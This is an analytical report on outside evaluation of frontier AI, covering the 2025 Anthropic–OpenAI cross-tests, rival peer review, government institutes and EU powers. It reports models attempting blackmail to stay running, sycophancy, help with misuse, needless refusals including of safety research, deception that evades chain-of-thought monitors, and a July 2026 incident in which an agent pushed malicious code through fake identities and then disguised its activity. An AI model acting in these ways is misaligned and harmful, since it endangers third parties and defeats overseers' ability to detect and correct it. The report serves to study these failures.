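Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. AI agents built on Claude held thousands of them, and an investigator agent examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, including drug synthesis and planning terrorist attacks, and often needed little more than a direct request.

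All the models were sometimes sycophantic, meaning they agreed with or flattered the user when they should not have. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to endorse a simulated user's delusions after resisting at first. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if it had a strong incentive and a clear opportunity. Anthropic was not acutely concerned about sabotage or loss of control with any of the models, but it was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

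### Where the results disagreed

| Behaviour | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | Claude models refused far more often than OpenAI's | o3 refused inappropriately most often, in about 4% of extreme scenarios, against less than 1% for Sonnet 4 |
| Helping with harmful requests | o4-mini was about as resistant as o3 | o4-mini was much more willing to help than o3 |
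| Scheming or sabotage | Almost no difference between the companies | Claude models succeeded at sabotage more often, mainly because they were more capable agents |

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about refusals mostly because they defined them differently. OpenAI counted refusals to answer factual questions, many of them obscure, and Anthropic counted needless refusals in strange situations. A customer who read only one report could still have misjudged which company's models were more cautious.

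The results for o4-mini are more important because Anthropic's tests found a weakness that OpenAI's jailbreak test did not. OpenAI's test disguised forbidden questions, and o4-mini was good at recognizing them. Anthropic often gave the model permissive instructions and then asked openly, and o4-mini helped. VentureBeat accurately grouped o4-mini with the models that resist jailbreaks but left out this weakness.

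It is less clear whether Anthropic told OpenAI anything new. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. That may be true, though OpenAI had an obvious reason to say so. The reports came out a few weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-5, too late for the findings to affect the release of the models they described.

### Tests built for the home team

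Both companies admitted that their tests suited some models better than others. For its multi-message conversations, OpenAI replayed prompts that people had found by attacking particular models, mainly its own. It had also developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models. The Claude models' good scores are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because Claude may have different weaknesses that OpenAI had not needed to look for.

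Most of Anthropic's tests gave models their tools in a format that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests also required writing the start of the model's answer, which OpenAI's interface does not let outsiders do. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score much of the material, so any bias in Claude could have affected the comparison.

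OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes misgraded Claude's responses because of their style. In one jailbreak test, a supposed landlord wanted help concealing discrimination against tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's response, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants. After reading many such cases, OpenAI concluded that grading errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. It published this explanation along with the scores, which a less scrupulous competitor might not have done.

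The 2025 exercise showed that competitors can be useful as ordinary outside testers, but it hardly tested them as technical peers, which is what sets them apart from other evaluators. METR or UK AISI could have run most of the tests, because they required access to a public model, not a training run. Neither company looked at the other's training data, earlier checkpoints, monitoring systems or internal models. Livermore's teams, by contrast, get the test data they need to simulate a Los Alamos warhead themselves.

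### Attempts at a second round

The companies do not appear to have published a second exchange. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to one. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting.

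Elon Musk, who heads the developer SpaceXAI, has become the idea's best-known supporter. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that in July 2026 Musk proposed that leading developers hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, and that rivals review new models before release. According to 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, a Chinese account of a later interview, each developer would open an interface to its competitors before releasing a model, and the competitors would run their own safety tools on the model. Musk argued that developers stop seeing their own mistakes, as authors do when they proofread their own books, and that models can learn to pass a familiar set of tests without becoming safer.

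Testing before release would improve on what was done in 2025, because the developer could still act on the results. But it would come too late for failures like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. Competitors given only an interface would also lack the training records, which they are unusually well qualified to read.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies intend to start their body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or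 early in 2027.

The new body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. 李 reported in September, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. So it might not lead any developer to examine another's model. Common rules might even make the companies' checks more alike. If the developers can decide who qualifies as an auditor, they will have some control over who checks them.

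### What a rival gains and loses

A competitor can gain customers by exposing the tested developer's flaws, which gives it a motive that no non-profit has. This motive weakens as the number of competitors grows. Suppose publishing a serious flaw costs the tested developer $100 million in sales, of which half goes to its competitors and half disappears because some customers lose trust in AI generally. A tester that is the only competitor gains $50 million, but one of five equal competitors gains only $10 million.

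The tested company may later test the company that tested it. Suppose it could retaliate by publishing a flaw that it would otherwise have played down, costing the first tester $100 million. Publishing the original flaw then makes commercial sense only if the chance of retaliation is below 50% when the first tester is the tested company's only competitor, or below 10% when it is one of five. These figures are invented, but the gain from exposing a rival is spread across the industry, while the retaliation falls on one company. Two companies that test each other repeatedly could easily start playing down each other's flaws.

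Assigning testers by lot would weaken this temptation, because a company would not know whether the rival it had just criticised would test it next. Sealing both sides' findings beforehand, as with disputed predictions, would also help. Simultaneous publication, as in 2025, partly helps, but only if neither side can soften its report after seeing a draft of the other's.

Anthropic and OpenAI showed little sign of hostility when they tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic rated o3 as better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI pointed out grading errors that had counted against Claude. This eases the worry that rivals will exaggerate each other's faults. It is weaker evidence against leniency, since readers cannot see criticisms that a company decided to leave out. Both companies also benefited from the general conclusion that no model was seriously misaligned, although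 this does not make the conclusion wrong.

Ehsan worries that two dominant companies could certify each other in a way that keeps smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer. Some people in the industry have the same concern about the planned standards body, particularly for open-source developers.

Legal liability gives companies a reason to avoid being tested. If a developer releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, and the model then causes harm, the warning becomes evidence against the developer. Musk said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". This has the benefit of making warnings hard to ignore, but a company can avoid receiving one by refusing the test. Ehsan argues that this may make voluntary cross-testing unstable, and that requiring every company to take part would remove the advantage of staying out. Such a rule would also stop a company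 from withdrawing when it expected a bad result.

### Trade secrets and distillation

Developers worry about revealing secrets even to evaluators that don't compete with them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Evaluation by a competitor would cause harm even before publication, since the competitor's staff would already have seen where the model was strong and where it failed.

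A tester could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is called distillation. Musk proposes auditing the logs, because he expects they would contain evidence of any attempt. Limiting the number of queries might also work. OpenAI's jailbreak test needed about 1,200 prompts per model and its scheming test 1,300 runs, which is probably far fewer than a competitor would want for distillation. Limits would be less effective if the tester also received raw chains of thought.

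The 2025 exercise came close to a dispute of this kind. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude shortly after the tests. Anthropic said OpenAI had violated its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the withdrawal was unrelated to the joint tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access and hoped such exchanges would become more regular.

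Even so, the rule is awkward for cross-testing, because the tester usually learns something from a good test. OpenAI, for example, found it valuable to study how both companies deal with hallucination, and reducing hallucination makes a model both safer and a better product. The companies would have to agree in their contract which lessons the tester may use, or have a neutral organisation run the tester's prompts and report only the failures. The second option would protect more secrets, but the rival's specialists could no longer follow up odd answers, and such follow-up is a large part of what makes them useful.

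### Competition law

Competitors that cooperate also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

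The companies disagree about how much antitrust law restricts their cooperation on safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. By then, OpenAI had been in contact with Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought such contact needed no exemption and pointed out that aviation companies have long helped each other with safety. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

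The lawsuit concerns slowing down, not testing, and companies that agree to exchange test results can still release what they like. The legal risk probably grows as the check becomes more powerful. A promise not to release a model until rivals had approved it would give their warnings real force, but it would also let competitors hold back each other's products. Another problem is that testing before release tells a competitor what is coming and roughly when.

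Regulators could help by issuing guidance that separates these cases. They could say, for instance, that competitors may report dangerous flaws to each other and to a public body, but may not discuss prices or launch dates or decide together whether a model goes on sale. The model's developer or the government would still decide whether to delay its release.

### Whether rivals have the same blind spots

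Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and the strongest models seem to overlap most. Even when two companies' models share a flaw, at least one of the companies may notice it, and a developer that has seen a failure in its own model knows what to look for in a competitor's. Anthropic found that every model in the 2025 exercise, including its own, would attempt blackmail. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall similar behaviour in models from across the industry and describe four newer kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

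Some weaknesses also differed between the companies' models. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor and guide a student without giving away the answer. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as an order from a programme director, but tended to give in when someone claimed that the rules had changed. o3 did the reverse. People who know one of these models well might think of attacks that the other model's developer had not tried. One calm message, supposedly from a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, worked on every model but one.

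Shared methods for detecting misbehaviour are a bigger concern. Researchers from both companies contributed to a paper arguing that monitoring the chain of thought is a fragile but effective way to notice scheming. When OpenAI read the two models' reasoning, it found that o3 was typically very explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception when it deceived. A monitor developed on models like o3 might miss the same behaviour in a model like Opus 4. OpenAI could see this contrast because it had a rival's model to compare with its own. If both companies' training had taught their models to avoid such words, neither company would have seen it.

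A rival also has the least reason to publish a flaw that its own products share. The 2025 reports partly dealt with this by including results for the tester's own models, and any future exchange should require the same. Pairing developers whose training methods differ most would also help. Those methods are secret, so a neutral body would have to ask each company about them in confidence before assigning the testers.

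## Government institutes as checkers

Government institutes don't sell AI models, so they have no product to protect. They can also draw on intelligence agencies, and a legislature could give them the power to demand access to a developer's models. The European Union can compel access, but Britain and the United States have not given this power to their institutes, which test frontier models only with the developers' agreement.

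### Mandates and agreements

UK AISI is part of the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests whether models could help with hacking or biological misuse, attacks the safeguards against such uses, and studies whether models stay within the limits people set. It has no direct regulatory powers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in July 2026 UK AISI had almost six times the funding of CAISI, its American counterpart, and more than three times the staff. CAISI had about $15 million for the year.

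On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and evaluates foreign systems.

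The list doesn't include the question of whether an American model might undermine its developer's monitoring, although the words "such as" mean it could still be covered. UK AISI does test for related behaviour. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but they did find that two Claude models frequently refused to engage with it. These refusals could matter to a developer that relies on its models for safety work.

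Voluntary agreements can provide good access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, models with some guardrails removed, and the chain of thought of its monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some defences so testers could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week in summer 2025, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

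CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and other software for its user. CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

These are OpenAI's own examples, and they concern flaws any company would want to fix. They don't show how OpenAI would respond if an institute rejected the argument in a safety case.

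### Orders from Washington

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI deleted its announcement a few days later at the White House's request, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2, a local news outlet. *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the administration did not disclose the terms.

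In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by *The Wall Street Journal*. CAISI still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model with UK AISI in July. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a congressional committee on China, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had requested that research in its own AI plan.

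The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months.

In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only selected companies would know the details. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally.

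CAISSI may therefore be independent of OpenAI's money and orders but not of the president's. Political pressure could bias its findings in either direction, because a government promoting its country's AI industry has a reason to play down a flaw, and one quarrelling with a developer has a reason to exaggerate it. Outsiders can't check for either bias if they can't see the reports or the criteria.

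### What the White House Accord requires

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
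2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

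The companies later agreed on dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

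OpenAI's November pilots with outside assessors plausibly count towards the third layer, as Mowshowitz accepts. But each company hires its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. CAISSI also has no role in the four layers in choosing auditors or repeating their work, although a government institute would be well placed to do both.

### One joint test or two opinions

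The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its December 2024 release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* explains that the institutes had access for a limited period, ran separate tests, told OpenAI their findings before the release, and published a shared report. Both institutes compared o1 with the same earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

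| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| American: 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| British: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 46% |
| American: improving machine-learning models | 48% | 49% |
| British: software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| British: general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

o1 did better than its predecessors in the American hacking test and worse in the British one, so anyone who saw only one result would have reached a conclusion that the other contradicted. Chance could explain part of the disagreement. In the American test, o1 solved 18 challenges, including every one that the other models solved. The best of those models solved 14, so it differed from o1 on only four. If two equally good models differed on four challenges, one or the other would solve all four one time in eight.

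The choice of challenges probably mattered too. The three that only o1 solved all involved cryptography, so a set with more cryptography would have favoured it. Models may also have seen public challenges during training. All the American challenges were public, whereas the British institute had developed 32 of its 47 privately.

The institutes each wrote or chose their own tasks, so they gave two separate opinions on what o1 could do. But both had received a version of the model that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They adjusted their software to compensate and warned that a better-optimised version might do better on many of the tests. If the adjustments were not enough, both sets of scores were too low, and comparing them could not have revealed the problem. Both institutes also depended on the same developer for access and were short of time.

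The shared report presented the American and British results separately, so readers could see that they disagreed. For biology, it contained only the American findings because the British institute chose not to publish its own.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* credits its tests to both institutes and does not separate their results. It came out in July 2026, a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the model. It estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The early results were useful, but readers should count the joint assessment as one opinion.

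### What the international exercises showed

Institutes in other countries have joined in similar work since November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. A second exercise tested models in ten languages. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. The network behind these exercises is now called NAAIMES.

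In the third exercise, the participants mainly studied how to test agents and did not set out to rank models. An agent's score can change with the wording of its instructions, its tools, the number of attempts it gets and the number of tokens it may use. The model's answers also vary randomly, so a single run provides little information. The institutes found that they had to read transcripts as well as scores, since an agent may fail because of a broken tool or pass in an unintended way.

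Two governments that report different scores for the same model may not actually disagree, and they could check by rerunning each other's tests.

### The July 2026 incident

A UK AISI test went wrong in July 2026. The institute had given agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks, with filters against hacking switched off and live internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people, organisations or services outside the simulation.

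In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

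Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI (2026) reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of 35 runs. The remaining five models had 44 clean runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in 21% of runs would still have nine clean runs about one time in eight, so these results don't show that any particular one of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

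The runs also influenced each other. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The 21% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start such behaviour by itself.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. A faulty prompt had led some agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, although Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. The institute had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

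Such settings had been common among evaluators, so several could have made the same mistake. Irregular, a security testing company, had a similar incident at about the same time, but by accident. It had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access when they did, and one of them attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. An outside checker needs containment as good as the developer's. UK AISI said it intended to have METR review what had gone wrong.

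### Two investigations of one event

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic both published analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour. In UK AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation so that the model could not reach anyone real. In the replays, as in July, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test and gave invalid justifications for thinking so.

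The researchers then varied the scenario. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This weakens the explanation that it had mistaken reality for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced behaviour in models from other companies.

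They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that it thought it was in a simulation. That seems right when the model gives bad reasons for thinking so, because it could find equally bad reasons during real use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the most serious transcript in detail, as well as the other eight. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic has an interest in blaming the test and UK AISI in blaming the model, but each accepted serious fault on its own side, which makes those admissions more credible.

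XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two bodies both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. UK AISI had found that newer models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested.

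The models' attack rates alone can't settle the disagreement. If a newer model attacks in 5% of runs and an older one in 20%, the newer model may be better trained, or it may recognise the test in three-quarters of its runs and behave well in those. Repeating the runs with that recognition suppressed could show which explanation is right.

UK AISI called Anthropic's analysis independent, which is true in that each organisation reached its own conclusions. But both started from the same July runs and relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. If Mythos 5's written reasoning didn't reflect why it acted, both could have misunderstood its motives.

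### What the EU can compel

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act does not itself require outside evaluation.

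A code of practice published in July 2025 goes further and commits developers who sign it to having qualified independent evaluators test such a model. Signatories can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version, a version with the fewest safeguards, and its chain of thought.

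The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. A developer can show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The second exception could become important, since few people are qualified to do this work and many of them will be busy with the auditing that companies promised in the White House Accord.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, evaluate the model itself. To do this, it can require access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer, including for refusing access, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

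| Body | Can it compel access? | Can it restrict a model? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | No |
| CAISSI | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for general-purpose models covered by the AI Act | Yes, through the Commission |

These powers are weaker for models that a developer keeps to itself. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack may be exempt. The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, which would help a small office. But appointing METR or Apollo to examine a model they had already assessed would add legal authority and not much of a second opinion.

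### What governments add

Governments' clearest advantage is knowledge that private evaluators lack. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security helped the American institute test o1, and UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Specialists at these agencies may know which obstacles actually stop an attacker. But their knowledge is harder to use in public, because an evaluator can't publish evidence that would reveal a secret.

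UK AISI's record suggests that technical skill and independence from day-to-day politics matter more than formal powers, at least while developers cooperate. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The difference in budgets probably explains some of this. Even a good evaluation has little value if decision-makers don't use it. CAISI was only marginally involved when the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, although it appears to have tested Mythos days earlier.

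Governments also compete for staff with developers that can pay far more. Bigger budgets would help institutes hire people and get computing power, but staff would still move between institutes and developers. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at CAISI, and is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Someone with that career is unusually well qualified to judge a safety case, but an institute needs cooling-off rules as much as a private auditor does.

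National interest is a harder problem. CAISSI must evaluate American models and also "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. It published assessments of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, in a summer when it was under orders to hold back its reviews. If an institute publishes more about foreign models than about domestic ones, readers may conclude that the foreign models have more flaws.

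Institutes answering to different governments can partly correct for this, since the US government can't give orders to a British institute. Their errors would overlap least if each chose its own tests and published its own findings, and if joint reports kept each institute's results separate. Britain has fewer frontier developers to protect than the United States, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. UK AISI still needs permission from the mostly American developers to test their models before release, and a hostile US administration could discourage them from giving it.

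Congress could strengthen the American institute by writing its duties into law. One bill under discussion in July, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do this and raise the institute's funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the institute license and oversee private auditors. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.
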